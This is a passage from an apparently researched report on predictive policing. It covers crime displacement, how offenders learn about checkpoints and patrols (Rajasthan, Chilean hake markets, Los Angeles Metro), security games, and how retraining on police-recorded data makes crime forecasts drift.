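Blattman and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they compared treated streets only with those more than 250 metres away. But streets in the crowded centre almost always end up near a treated street, whatever the random draw, and they may have more crime for other reasons. A simple comparison would mistake that extra crime for displacement. The researchers therefore weighted each street according to its chance of ending up in its group, and repeated the random assignment many times on a computer to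 see what effects chance alone would produce. Without these corrections, the estimated displacement would have been much larger and highly significant. The criticism describes the map accurately, but it doesn't by itself overturn the result.

**Type of crime.** Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who wants money will look for another target, while a drunken fight that a patrol prevents is unlikely to happen on another street. Their estimates for property and violent crime differ significantly, although they did not adjust for comparing several types of crime. Their explanation also fits the rise in robbery around the Newark patrols and the behavior of drunk drivers in Rajasthan, India, who took other roads to avoid checkpoints.

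Motive probably affects whether crime moves when patrols increase, but property crime does not always move, and violent crime sometimes does. When police guarded certain blocks in Buenos Aires after a terrorist attack, car theft there fell by 75 percent, with no sign that it moved one or two blocks away. In a large trial in Medellín, Colombia, car theft fell both on the patrolled streets and near them. In the Philadelphia foot-patrol trial, the crime that moved was violent. Studies also define the categories differently. The Bogotá study counts violent robbery as property crime, which many American studies would not.

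Bogotá spread its patrols over hundreds of streets, some with only moderate crime, and officers there did more of their usual work. Many of the American programmes were more concentrated, and about a third of the tests in the Campbell review involved problem-oriented policing, in which police try to change whatever makes a place attractive for crime. This approach had larger effects than extra patrols and enforcement. The inclusion of moderate-crime streets doesn't fully explain the difference in results, since patrols alone did not reduce crime even on Bogotá's worst streets.

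This last difference seems the most important. Benefits can't spread from a street where patrols achieved nothing, so Bogotá's lack of diffusion may follow from its weak direct effect. The trials disagree about the effect of patrols on the patrolled street at least as much as about their effect on nearby streets.

### Hot spots that dissolve and hot spots that move

PredPol's aftershock formula suggests one reason some hot spots disappear after police attention and others do not. If a street is a hot spot because one burglary has led to another, a patrol that prevents the next burglary also prevents any that would have followed from it. Such a hot spot can disappear without offenders moving elsewhere. It might also have faded without the police, which is another reason to use a control group.

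If a street has a high background rate of crime because an unguarded car park attracts thieves, patrols may keep them away, but the car park is just as attractive once the officers leave. Meanwhile, a thief who wants a car has a reason to find a similar car park.

The model's estimate that about 13 percent of burglaries in the San Fernando Valley were aftershocks gives a rough idea of how much crime could be prevented by breaking chains. If each aftershock really was a consequence of the earlier burglary, preventing 100 burglaries would prevent about 15 more, five or six of them at other houses nearby. This form of diffusion is small, but it does not require offenders to fear the police.

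The formula can't show a hot spot moving because it doesn't represent offenders. Models that represent them, such as the burglary simulation in which police respond after a delay, can show this movement.

PredPol mostly sent officers to steady hot spots. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, most of its boxes were still in the same place a month later, whereas hot spots caused by aftershocks would have faded within weeks. Patrols in such boxes are more likely to hold crime down than to end it. Whether thieves then go elsewhere depends on what else is available to them. Tobón expects little displacement of crimes with a lasting motive if the profitable places are few and can't move, or if offenders readily give up when arrest becomes more likely. Watching a city's only unguarded car park may therefore prevent most of its car thefts, but if the city has fifty, thieves may just move to the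 ones police aren't watching.

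## How offenders learn about enforcement and respond

Thieves can only move to car parks that police aren't watching if they know which ones those are. Police rarely tell them, so they mostly find out by running into officers. If thieves learn slowly, police can keep officers at the car park with the most thefts and catch people there for months, but if they learn within days, keeping officers there mostly drives them elsewhere.

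The best evidence on how fast offenders learn comes from a crackdown on drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed checkpoints with ones that moved. The campaign used no predictive software, but each police chief ranked the best sites in advance, which serves much the same purpose as a hot-spot forecast.

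### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

The trial covered 223 police stations in two rounds, in the autumns of 2010 and 2011. Each station chief picked the three best local places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 stations to hold every checkpoint at the top-ranked site, 72 to move at random among all three sites, and 76 to hold none. The stations with a fixed site also always used the day of the week the chief thought best, so drivers could predict both the place and the day.

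Checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m. The researchers also varied whether stations held them one, two or three times a week, and whether the campaign lasted for as little as one month or as long as three. A driver caught drunk temporarily lost the vehicle and usually paid a fine of 2,000 rupees, about $50. Drivers had seen almost no enforcement before this. Surveyors visited control stations on 925 nights and found police running a checkpoint on seven of them.

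In the week after the campaign ended, all stations were supposed to hold one last checkpoint at their second-best site. The fixed stations had never checked there, so this last round could show whether drunk drivers had moved to another road.

### Which stations had fewer accidents

Banerjee and colleagues found that checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent over the campaign and the following 90 days. Their introduction and tables show that these figures are averages for all the stations that held checkpoints, whether fixed or rotating. In their abstract, however, they attribute the reductions to rotating checkpoints, as they did in the 2019 version of the paper.

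| Stations | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating, run by local officers | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed, run by local officers | −8% (not significant) | −22% (not significant) |

At some stations, teams from a reserve force ran the checkpoints instead of local officers. Including these teams' checkpoints brings the reductions at rotating stations to about 30 percent. J-PAL, a research centre on poverty, gives similar figures of 29 and 30 percent in *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, its summary of earlier estimates.

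In the trial, rotating checkpoints reduced accidents significantly more than fixed ones. There is little evidence on whether they also prevented more deaths, because the estimated fall in deaths with fixed checkpoints, though fairly large, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the fall with rotating ones.

The police accident reports did not record whether a driver had been drinking. Police held only 63 percent of the planned checkpoints that surveyors visited, though this share was about the same for fixed and rotating sites. The researchers registered the trial almost six years after the campaign ended (Banerjee 2017), so the registry entry can't show which comparisons they had planned in advance.

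### Fewer catches without fewer accidents

Surveyors counted an average of about 1.3 drunk drivers caught per checkpoint. At fixed sites, the number fell by about 0.1 with each week of the campaign, or by about one driver a night over ten weeks, while at rotating sites it hardly changed. Each additional weekly checkpoint also reduced the number caught at fixed sites by about half a driver per night, but not at rotating sites.

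The accident figures suggest that the rotating checkpoints reduced drunk driving and the fixed one did not, though a chief who looked only at catches could easily conclude the opposite. Catches at a site fall both when drivers stay sober and when they take another road, so the chief can't tell from the count alone which has happened. Accidents across the station's whole area are a better measure because they include the roads without officers.

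In the last round of checkpoints, police at the second-best site caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers in rotating areas than in control areas. They also caught 32 percent fewer in fixed areas, even though that road had never had a checkpoint there. The 32 percent difference is statistically significant only when the analysis accounts for the time since the previous checkpoint, and the effect then fades within about 39 days. Only 109 stations held this last checkpoint, 32 of them in fixed areas, so the estimates are rough. If the result is right, drivers who saw police on the first road suspected that the second was risky too.

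Sober drivers also seem to have avoided the police. Drunk drivers probably make up only 2 to 3 percent of traffic, but with two checkpoints a week, traffic at the top-ranked site fell by roughly a quarter in areas with fixed checkpoints and a third in areas with rotating ones. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that some of the sober drivers had no licence or wanted to avoid delay and harassment.

Some drivers may also have travelled earlier to avoid the evening checks. Daytime accidents rose at rotating stations, though not significantly.

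### A driver who learns by trying roads

To explain these patterns, Banerjee and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit model. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds, who can learn about a machine only by playing it. In the Rajasthan model, the machines are three roads, and a person who has been drinking can drive on one of them or stay at home. The immediate value of driving on road $r$ is

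$$u_r = d_r - \pi\,\lambda_r\,c$$

Here $d_r$ is how much the driver likes driving drunk on that road, $\pi$ is the driver's belief that a crackdown is under way, $\lambda_r$ is the chance the driver assigns to meeting a checkpoint on that road during a crackdown, and $c$ is the driver's loss from meeting one. Staying at home has a value of zero.

Drivers in the model suspect nothing until they meet their first checkpoint, and after that each trip changes their beliefs. A driver who has met $k$ checkpoints in $n$ trips on a road estimates its risk as $(a+k)/(a+b+n)$, where $a$ and $b$ describe the initial belief. If $a+b$ is large, the driver barely reacts to one more trip, as if they had already driven the road many times. If $a+b$ is close to zero, a single trip can change the estimate completely.

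A trip without a checkpoint is also a sign that the crackdown may be over. Suppose a driver is 75 percent sure that there is a crackdown and thinks it would put police on this road on half of all nights. After one clear trip, the driver's confidence falls to 60 percent. It falls further because the crackdown might end that night. A driver who stays at home learns nothing about the police, so it can be worth risking an unfamiliar road to find out whether it is safe.

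The researchers estimated drivers' beliefs and preferences by finding the values that best reproduced the accidents and the catches of drivers in the trial. They estimated that drivers initially put the nightly chance of a checkpoint during a crackdown at 14.5 percent on the first road, 11.9 percent on the second and 6.2 percent on the third. Drivers changed their minds about the first and third roads almost immediately, but they gave their initial belief about the second as much weight as eight nights of experience.

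This could explain the surprising result at the second-best site. A driver who meets police on the first road thinks the second is too risky. The third looks safer, so the driver tries it, finds no police and keeps using it. At fixed stations, that leaves the third road open for drunk driving. But surveyors did not measure drunk driving on the third road in those areas, so nobody observed the move that the model predicts.

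The model reproduces the ranking of the two strategies better than the size of the gap between them. In simulations with the estimated beliefs, fixed checkpoints reduce night accidents by about 13 percent and rotating ones by about 19 percent, a much smaller difference than in the trial. The model also assumes that drivers learn only from their own trips. The researchers looked for a sudden drop in accidents on the night after a checkpoint, which would have suggested that news was spreading. They found none, but accidents were so rare that the test could have missed a 25 percent drop.

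### A campaign of 100 days or of 20

Banerjee and colleagues then used the model to find the best way for a station to use 20 checkpoints within 120 days. They varied only the length of the campaign and the share of checkpoints on the first road.

| Drivers' beliefs at the start | Best length | Share on first road | Fall in drunk driving over 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
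| Correct on average | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

Drivers in Rajasthan were used to crackdowns that soon ended. They put the chance of a crackdown ending on any given night at about 21 percent, so they expected half of all crackdowns to end within three nights. Meeting a checkpoint therefore made them cautious only briefly. Spreading 20 checkpoints over 100 days gives one about every five nights, which repeatedly renews that caution. Twelve of the 20 go to the second and third roads, because drivers expect less checking there and would otherwise switch to them.

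Banerjee and colleagues offer another reason for the long campaign, which is that it gradually teaches drivers to expect longer crackdowns. This doesn't fit their estimates well. Drivers held their belief about duration as firmly as if they had nearly 2,000 nights of experience, so another 100 nights would lower the chance they assigned to a crackdown ending on a given night from 20.7 percent to only about 19.7 percent. Repeated reminders seem a better explanation.

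In the second scenario, drivers know from long experience how long campaigns last and how often each road has a checkpoint, but not when a campaign has begun. A driver who meets police expects the campaign to go on for weeks and knows that the other roads may have checkpoints too. The police only need as many drivers as possible to see a checkpoint soon, so they hold one every night for 20 nights, including 18 nights on the road with the most drunk drivers. The other two checkpoints stop drivers from treating the remaining roads as safe.

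The near-total success of the short campaign depends on a very high estimate of how much drivers lose by meeting the police, and the standard error is almost as large as the estimate. It also depends on police turning up every night. When the researchers allow for skipped checkpoints, the best short campaign lengthens to 37 days according to their table, or 43 according to their text. Still, the comparison is a good reason for a city with regular breath tests not to copy the plan that suited Rajasthan.

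### Learning to get past an inspection

Offenders can also learn what to do when an inspector arrives. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) studied this in Chile, where the government bans sales of Pacific hake, a threatened fish, every September. They randomly varied how often inspectors visited street markets and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule. Meanwhile, surveyors posing as shoppers tried to buy hake.

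Predictable inspections became less effective over time because vendors learned the schedule and sold hake on other days. Frequent inspections were also less effective than occasional ones because they gave vendors more chances to learn what inspectors overlooked. Many vendors began hiding their hake and selling it to customers who asked.

A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how extra inspections can backfire. Suppose a vendor earns 10 from a day's hake sales and the fine is 40. The vendor sells as long as the chance of an inspection seems to be at most 25 percent. If earlier inspections have taught the vendor a way to hide the fish that costs 2 and fools the inspector half the time, the vendor will sell at a perceived chance of up to 40 percent, since 10 − 2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 0. Extra inspections that raise the perceived chance from 20 to 35 percent would therefore stop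 a vendor who hasn't learned the trick, but not one who has.

In Rajasthan, by contrast, accidents seemed to fall further where police stations with rotating checkpoints held more of them, although the estimates are noisy. Drunk drivers have few ways to cheat a breathalyser test. More enforcement is most likely to backfire where offenders can easily hide what they are doing, as with drugs or stolen goods.

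### Committing to a random schedule

Security games model the extreme case, in which the offender learns the police's patrol strategy completely. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, describe the standard form, a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. The police commit to probabilities for where officers will be. The offender watches long enough to learn those probabilities and picks the best target, but can't know where the officers will be on a particular day.

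Suppose police have one patrol and two sites, worth 10 and 6 to an offender who gains nothing at a guarded site. If the patrol guards the first site with probability $p$, the offender expects $10(1-p)$ there and $6p$ at the second. The police want to make the larger of these two amounts as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

$$10(1-p) = 6p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.625$$

The offender's expected gain is then 3.75 at either site. Always guarding the more valuable site leaves a gain of 6 at the other.

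| Patrol plan | Gain for an offender who knows the plan | Gain for an offender who always tries the first site |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first site | 6 | 0 |
| Guard it on five days in eight, on a calendar the offender can learn | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Toss a fair coin each day | 5 | 5 |
| Guard it with a 62.5% chance each day | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The second and fourth plans give each site the same amount of protection. An offender who has learned the calendar gains twice as much as one who knows only the odds, because the offender can go to the unguarded site every day. Random patrols are useful here because they deny the offender that information. (They also bring in data from places that a forecast would neglect, which is a separate reason to use them.)

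The right-hand column shows the drawback of randomizing. Always guarding the first site works perfectly against an offender who hasn't learned anything. Even if the offender learns the plan and switches to the second site, always guarding the first is still better than randomizing over a 90-day campaign, as long as the learning takes more than about 34 days. Catches at Rajasthan's fixed sites fell within weeks, so any advantage from fixed guarding there would probably have been brief.

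Security agencies first used these games against terrorists, who may study a target for months. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists systems that have randomised checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007 and US air marshals' assignments since 2009. *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024) adds patrols against poachers in Uganda. Few street offenders would study police patrols for that long, but some could learn a simple routine.

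### A field test on Los Angeles trains

Patrol schedules are easier to test against fare evasion than against terrorism because fare evasion happens all the time. The Los Angeles Metro had no ticket barriers, and sheriff's officers checked passengers on trains and in stations. In four of five trials of the first game-theoretic schedules, an interruption such as writing a citation made officers miss the next train on their list. Delle Fave and colleagues therefore put the schedules on a smartphone app that could give officers a new random plan from wherever they were.

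They tested the new version over 21 days in the summer of 2013. A pair of officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniformly random schedules, which made every move equally likely, on the other 10. The officers did not know which kind they had. They caught an average of 15.52 fare evaders per half hour with the game-theoretic schedules and 9.55 with the random ones. Officers were allowed to leave a location they thought was unpromising, and they did so on eight of the ten days with random schedules but never with the game-theoretic ones.

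The advantage of the game-theoretic schedules came almost entirely from checking more people. Officers checked about 97 passengers per half hour under these schedules and 61 under the others, and in both cases they caught about 16 percent of those they checked. The game-theoretic schedules used passenger numbers to send officers to busier trains and stations, and a simple rule of following the crowds might have done as well. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge they had no time to test such a rule, and they expect passengers would eventually learn it.

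The trial also could not show whether unpredictability works, because both kinds of schedule were random and passengers had too little time to learn either. It measured how many people the officers caught rather than deterrence, and that number would have fallen if passengers had started buying tickets in response to the patrols. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) discusses the same conflict between deterring fare evaders and catching them, because uniformed inspectors discourage people from travelling without a ticket, while plain-clothes inspectors are more likely to catch those who do.

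### Offenders who respond to what they see

*Keeping pace with criminals* (Zhang, Sinha and Tambe, 2015) models opportunistic offenders who go somewhere else when they see an officer. It uses three years of crime reports and patrol rosters from the University of Southern California, covering 3,285 shifts. The campus police divided the area into five zones and each day into three shifts.

The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which links quantities that change over time. For each shift, it includes the number of officers in each zone, the number of reported crimes, and the number of offenders, which nobody observes. From the officer and crime counts, the researchers estimate how likely an offender is to commit a crime at a given level of police presence and where the offender is likely to go next. They use expectation-maximization, the same iterative procedure that PredPol used to separate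 background crimes from aftershocks.

Zhang and colleagues assume that offenders act independently, all behave alike and notice only the officers in their own zone. With police and offender numbers reduced to two levels each, the model needs 100 parameters to describe movement. A model in which offenders' movements could depend on the situation in every zone at once would need more than 32,768 parameters, far too many for the data.

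A planning program uses the fitted model to choose where officers should go in each shift. The researchers project that its plans would reduce crime by about half compared with the actual patrols. They did not test this on the campus. The model predicted total crime well under the existing patrols, but that is weak evidence about what would happen under very different ones. The campus police may also have sent more officers where they expected trouble, which would make it hard to tell from the records how much crime those officers deterred.

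The projection also assumes that offenders don't change their behavior during each ten-day test. Zhang and colleagues expect them to change it once they notice the new patrols, so they recommend refitting the model often. In a separate simulation of 600 shifts, crime rose as the time between updates grew from two shifts to ten.

The campus model also leads to a different conclusion about randomness than security games do. In a security game, changing the odds that police cover each target changes which one the offender chooses. In the campus model, offenders respond only to the officers in front of them, so the expected crime under a random mix of plans is the average of the crime under each plan. The police therefore do best by always using the plan with the least expected crime. That plan can still move officers from shift to shift. But if offenders came to recognise its pattern, as drivers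 in Rajasthan seem to have done with the fixed checkpoints, the campus police would have a reason to randomise.

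## How models drift as police and offenders react

The campus study recommends refitting a model often, but this helps the model keep up with offenders only if the new records show what offenders are doing. Patrols also affect those records, because officers record crimes they discover and prevent others by deterring offenders. Refitting can therefore reinforce the forecast that sent the patrol if discovery has the larger effect, or undo it if deterrence does.

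### One patrol, two effects

Imagine a cell with 100 crimes a month and no patrol. Residents report 40 percent of them, the rate that Semsar and colleagues used for Baltimore, so 40 crimes enter the records. Police then start patrolling the cell and prevent 16 percent of its crime, the average reduction in the hot spots trials. Of the 84 crimes that remain, residents report 33.6. If officers discover a share $q$ of the other 50.4, the number of recorded crimes is

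$$33.6 + 50.4\,q$$

Recorded crime rises above its earlier level of 40 if $q$ is above about 12.7 percent. If officers discover 20 percent of the unreported crimes, recorded crime rises by 9 percent to 43.7, although real crime has fallen by 16 percent. A model retrained on these records will raise the cell's score. If officers discover only 5 percent, recorded crime falls to 36.1 and the score falls too.

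For a reporting rate $r$ and a prevented share $p$, the break-even point is $q^* = rp/[(1-r)(1-p)]$. It varies enormously with the reporting rate:

| Share of crimes that residents report | Share of the rest that officers must discover to hide a 16% fall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 40% | 12.7% |
| 60% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 76.2% |
| 90% | Impossible |

Drug possession belongs at the top of the table, where a few searches are enough to make recorded offences rise even when actual offences fall. Car theft belongs near the bottom because owners usually report it, so patrols that reduce it will almost always lower the area's score.

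The calculation assumes that residents report the same share of crimes whether or not police are around. If the patrol made residents more willing to call, and reporting rose from 40 to 47.6 percent, the 84 remaining crimes would produce 40 reports, and the records would show no fall in crime even if officers discovered no crimes themselves. The 16 percent reduction is also uncertain because it comes largely from trials that measured crime using police data, so officers' discoveries may already have hidden part of the real reduction.

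### Patrols that chase crime between cells

The example can be extended by adding an identical cell, B, next to the patrolled one, A. Each month police send their one patrol to whichever cell had more recorded crime the month before. If half of the 16 crimes the patrol prevents in A move to B, A has 84 crimes and B has 108, of which residents report 43.2. This is more displacement than most hot spots trials found.

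| Share of unreported crime discovered in A | Recorded crime in A | Recorded crime in B | Next patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.1 | 43.2 | B |
| 15% | 41.2 | 43.2 | B |
| 25% | 46.2 | 43.2 | A |

Below a discovery rate of about 19 percent, the patrol moves to B, the same thing happens there, and the patrol returns to A a month later. The forecast is wrong every time because it predicts the peak in the cell where police are about to suppress crime. Above 19 percent, the patrol never leaves A. Real crime in the two cells totals 192 in every row, so neither pattern is better for the city as a whole. But in the last row, the residents of A live with a permanent patrol although their cell is no worse than B.

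The patrol would also alternate if no crime moved, as long as officers discovered less than 12.7 percent. Cell B would then have its usual 40 reports and A would have fewer. An analyst who sees the hot spot jump back and forth may conclude that offenders are moving when only the patrol is moving.

Hardt (2026) works out the gradual version of this process in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In a simple form of his model, a cell's next count is $s + \beta f$, where $f$ is the current forecast, $s$ is the part of the count that doesn't depend on the forecast, and $\beta$ is the change in the count for each extra crime forecast. For police data, $\beta$ is positive where discovery outweighs deterrence and negative where deterrence is stronger. If retraining sets the next forecast equal to the latest count, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from its fixed point by $\beta$.

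With $s = 150$ and $\beta = -0.5$, the resting point is 100. A forecast of 120 leads to 90, then 105, then 97.5, overshooting by less each time. If $\beta$ were below −1, the swings would grow. This seems implausible if police assign patrols in proportion to the forecasts, because one extra forecast crime would have to remove more than one crime from the records, but it is much more plausible if they use a cut-off.

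Hardt proves that a penalty on large forecasts can stabilize retraining. The forecasts come out too low, but they keep the right proportions if $\beta$ is the same everywhere, which is probably not true in a city. For example, if a burglary cell has $s = 100$ and $\beta = -0.5$, and a drug cell has $s = 90$ and $\beta = 0.2$, ordinary retraining settles at $s/(1-\beta)$, which is about 67 for the burglary cell and 112.5 for the drug cell. The ranking reverses only because patrols reduce recorded crime in the burglary cell and increase it in the drug cell. Since $s$ is a count of recorded crimes, it also reflects any unevenness in reporting.

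Three forecasts in a row are enough to estimate the feedback. In the example that begins at 120, the forecast changes by −30 and then by +15, and dividing the second change by the first gives $\beta = -0.5$. But the estimate assumes nothing else changed between the refits. If crime or reporting was shifting for other reasons, as Hardt points out, the ratio no longer isolates the effect of the forecasts.

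### Changes in inputs, in crime and in recording

Engineers usually distinguish two kinds of drift. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) defines data drift as a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, and concept drift as a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome. Police data need a third category because the outcome in the data is recorded crime, and recording can change even when crime does not.

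The pandemic changed the inputs of any model that relies on recent crime. In Beijing, residential burglary and the theft of non-motor vehicles fell, and most of the earlier hot areas shrank or disappeared, according to *The Impact of Urban Facilities on Crime*. A model that receives data on fewer burglaries will still correctly predict fewer, as long as a recent burglary raises the risk next door by as much as it used to.

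In Los Angeles, the relation between land use and burglary changed during the pandemic restrictions of 2020. Hill, Raber and Gulledge (2022), in *Down with the sickness?*, compared burglary under the strictest restrictions with earlier periods over ten years. Burglary fell in residential areas, where people were now at home all day, and rose in commercial and industrial areas. A model trained on data from before the restrictions would have kept sending patrols to residential streets where the risk had fallen.

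Even the COVID-19 pandemic did not change patterns of crime and demand for police everywhere. Of the nine other studies of pandemic burglary that Hill and colleagues list, three found that commercial burglary rose, one found that it fell, and the rest found no change or mixed results. In Antwerp, *The impact of strict measures as a result of the COVID-19 pandemic* compared where people needed the police before, during and after the first lockdown. Every pair of phases scored at least 0.978 on an index where 1 means an identical pattern of streets.

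A police pullback changes what crime gets recorded. After Freddie Gray died from injuries he suffered in Baltimore police custody in 2015, the department pulled back for about a month, and arrests dropped while homicides and non-fatal shootings rose. Semsar and colleagues list the pullback, looting and emboldened offenders among the reported causes, so the rise in violence can't be attributed to the pullback alone. Whatever caused the rise, a model trained on drug arrests from that period would have treated less police work as less drug crime.

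Administrative changes can do the same less noticeably. Suppose a force introduces a phone app for reporting bicycle theft, and the share of thefts reported in a student district rises from 30 to 45 percent. Recorded thefts there go up by half even though no more bicycles are stolen than before. Similarly, if a new rule reclassified garage break-ins from theft to burglary, suburbs with many garages would immediately become burglary hot spots in the data.

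The distinction matters because retraining suits only some of these changes. It is the right response to what happened in Los Angeles, if enough new data exist. Practitioners in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* described cases where retraining did not restore performance, because too little time had passed to collect new data or because the change had made the model's inputs useless. After a change in recording, retraining does harm because it teaches the model that the student district has become more dangerous. Patrols and the offenders who react to them can cause all of these changes at once, and a drop in accuracy looks much the same whichever change caused it.

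### Measured losses of accuracy

The best measurement of how the accuracy of crime predictions changes over time concerns predictions about people rather than places. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) followed 1,057 people from Chicago neighbourhoods. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s.

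A simple model with six classic risk factors, such as sex, self-control and family poverty, overestimated the younger group's risk of arrest by about 89 percent, and a fuller model with 35 factors overestimated it by 56 percent. When the simple model gave someone in that group a 40 percent chance of arrest, the actual chance was about 21 percent. The error appeared in all three racial and ethnic groups in the study, so it is distinct from racial bias.

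The models' ability to rank people declined less. A common measure of this ability is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who was later arrested than to one who wasn't. The AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.669 for the simple model and only from 0.730 to 0.712 for the fuller one. Sampson (2026), one of the researchers, stresses that a tool can rank people correctly and still exaggerate how risky anyone is. Inflated scores do no direct harm if police visit the top hundred names on a list, but if police visit everyone above a fixed score, they will visit many more people than they should.

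Montana and colleagues found that the relation between the risk factors and arrest had changed, so scaling every score down to match the fall in arrests would not fully fix the problem. Models trained on the older and younger groups agreed on average on only 53 percent of the people in the riskiest quarter of the younger group. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since each model was trained on a few hundred people at most. Different methods trained on the same group agreed more, but they share whatever quirks that group has, so the comparison does not rule out noise.

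The study measures how much accuracy a model can lose over roughly a decade when nobody updates it. It doesn't involve a feedback loop, because no officer acted on the predictions. It also can't separate the effect of young people offending less from the effect of police arresting them less.

Few studies have measured how much accuracy place-based forecasts lose in use. The Baltimore simulation tracked accuracy for 300 days, but it replayed past crimes and did not involve real patrols. Departments therefore largely have to guess how often to refit a patrol model and how much of any loss of accuracy comes from the patrols themselves.

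### Stable models that are far from the best

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out a general framework for forecasts that change what they forecast. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. One of their examples is a forecast of crime locations that directs police, who may then deter crime. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, describes the effect as a shift in the data caused by deploying a model. This shift can make the model's predictions inaccurate or self-fulfilling.

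The framework rests on a map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, from a model with parameters $\theta$ to the data that would result from using it. The performative risk of the model is its average loss on those data:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is a case drawn from the data and $\ell$ is the loss, usually a measure of error. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower risk when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. A performatively stable model, such as the urn that sends every patrol to one area, only needs to have the lowest risk on the data that *it* produces. Retraining is a search for stable models and does not test what data a different model would have produced.

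Suppose one patrol can guard only one of two car parks at a time, and victims report every theft. The larger car park has ten thefts a week whether or not police are there. The smaller one has eight, or four if police are there. A model that sends the patrol to the car park with the highest forecast will choose the larger one, correctly predict ten thefts there and eight at the other, and produce the same forecast after retraining. The city then has 18 thefts a week, compared with 14 if the patrol guarded the smaller car park. But if the patrol did move there, the retrained model would forecast ten thefts and four, and send it back to the larger one. To find the better plan, the model would have to predict how many thefts a patrol would prevent at each site.

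The gap between stable and optimal models can be arbitrarily large. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem whose only stable model is also the worst one available. In one version, each retraining multiplies the model's single parameter by 0.75. Starting from 2, the parameter shrinks towards zero, and the loss rises with every refit, from −1 towards 0, its highest possible value. They designed the example to show that retraining can do this, and it doesn't resemble a crime forecast. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the model barely affects the data and the loss is well behaved, but Miller and colleagues reply that the bound on that distance is often too large to be useful.

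A performatively optimal model isn't necessarily good policy either. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and each percentage point above that forecast adds a fifth of a point. The stable model predicts 62.5 percent and is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 66.7 percent, and the coin lands heads 63.3 percent of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, because the higher forecast moves the coin further from fifty-fifty and makes it easier to predict. Similarly, where officers discover most of the crime, a department that picks the model with the smallest error on its own records could be choosing one that exaggerates crime.

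The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Offenders who learn violate this assumption, as the falling catches at Rajasthan's fixed checkpoints suggest. The police plan there stayed the same, but drivers changed their behavior. Hardt's analysis does allow the response to vary over time. If the feedback is weak enough, the influence of the starting point still fades with retraining, but there may be no single stable forecast to settle on.

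### Accurate forecasts and working systems

In the cell with 100 crimes, a forecast of 40 recorded crimes is correct if the patrol neither prevents nor discovers any crimes. It is also correct if the patrol prevents 16 crimes and officers discover 12.7 percent of the unreported ones that remain. If the patrol prevents the same 16 crimes but officers discover no unreported ones, the forecast looks about a fifth too high, although the police prevented just as much crime. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes the same difficulty in medicine, where illness is often predicted in order to prevent it, so acting on a prediction can make the model look worse.

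Better statistics on the same records don't solve this. A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often crime occurs, so that, for example, 5 percent of the cells given a 5 percent chance of crime have one. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that calibrated forecasts are always achievable for outcomes within a bounded range, however the outcomes respond to them. He also proves that such a forecast can pass every calibration test on the data it produces and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Someone who looked only at those data might think the model predicted events very well without influencing them.

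*From Data to Action* (Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana, 2026) compared models that predict whether a 300-metre cell in Newark, New Jersey, will have a recorded crime in a given month. For aggravated assault and homicide, the models classified between 65 and 73 percent of cases correctly, and simple models that a practitioner can interpret did nearly as well as complex ones. The study used offences with fairly stable reporting, which limits one source of drift. Its results can help a department choose between models, but they don't show whether crime would fall if officers followed the most accurate one, because the study tested forecasts against crimes that Newark's police recorded under the patrols they had at the time.

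### Reports drafted by AI

Some police forces now use language models to draft incident reports, often from body-camera audio. It is not yet known whether this adds a new kind of drift. A model like PredPol's uses only the type, time and place of a crime, so the wording of a report would affect its predictions only if the draft led an officer to choose a different offence or file a report they would otherwise have skipped.

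The second possibility seems more plausible, because paperwork gives officers a reason not to record minor offenses. Suppose that officers in the patrolled cell come across 15 percent of the unreported crimes but write up only two thirds of those. The records would then show 38.6 crimes, fewer than the 40 before the patrol began. If drafting software saved officers enough time to write up all of them, the records would show 41.2. The cell's score would rise instead of falling, with no change in crime or in what officers saw.

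Software could also change the records abruptly. Officers differ in how they describe a shove or a broken window, and in a large force those differences partly average out. An update to a shared drafting tool might shift every officer's reports in the same direction on the same day. But it might also make reports more consistent, which would reduce one source of error. Comparing offence codes from units that adopt the software early with codes from units that adopt it later would help show which effect is larger.

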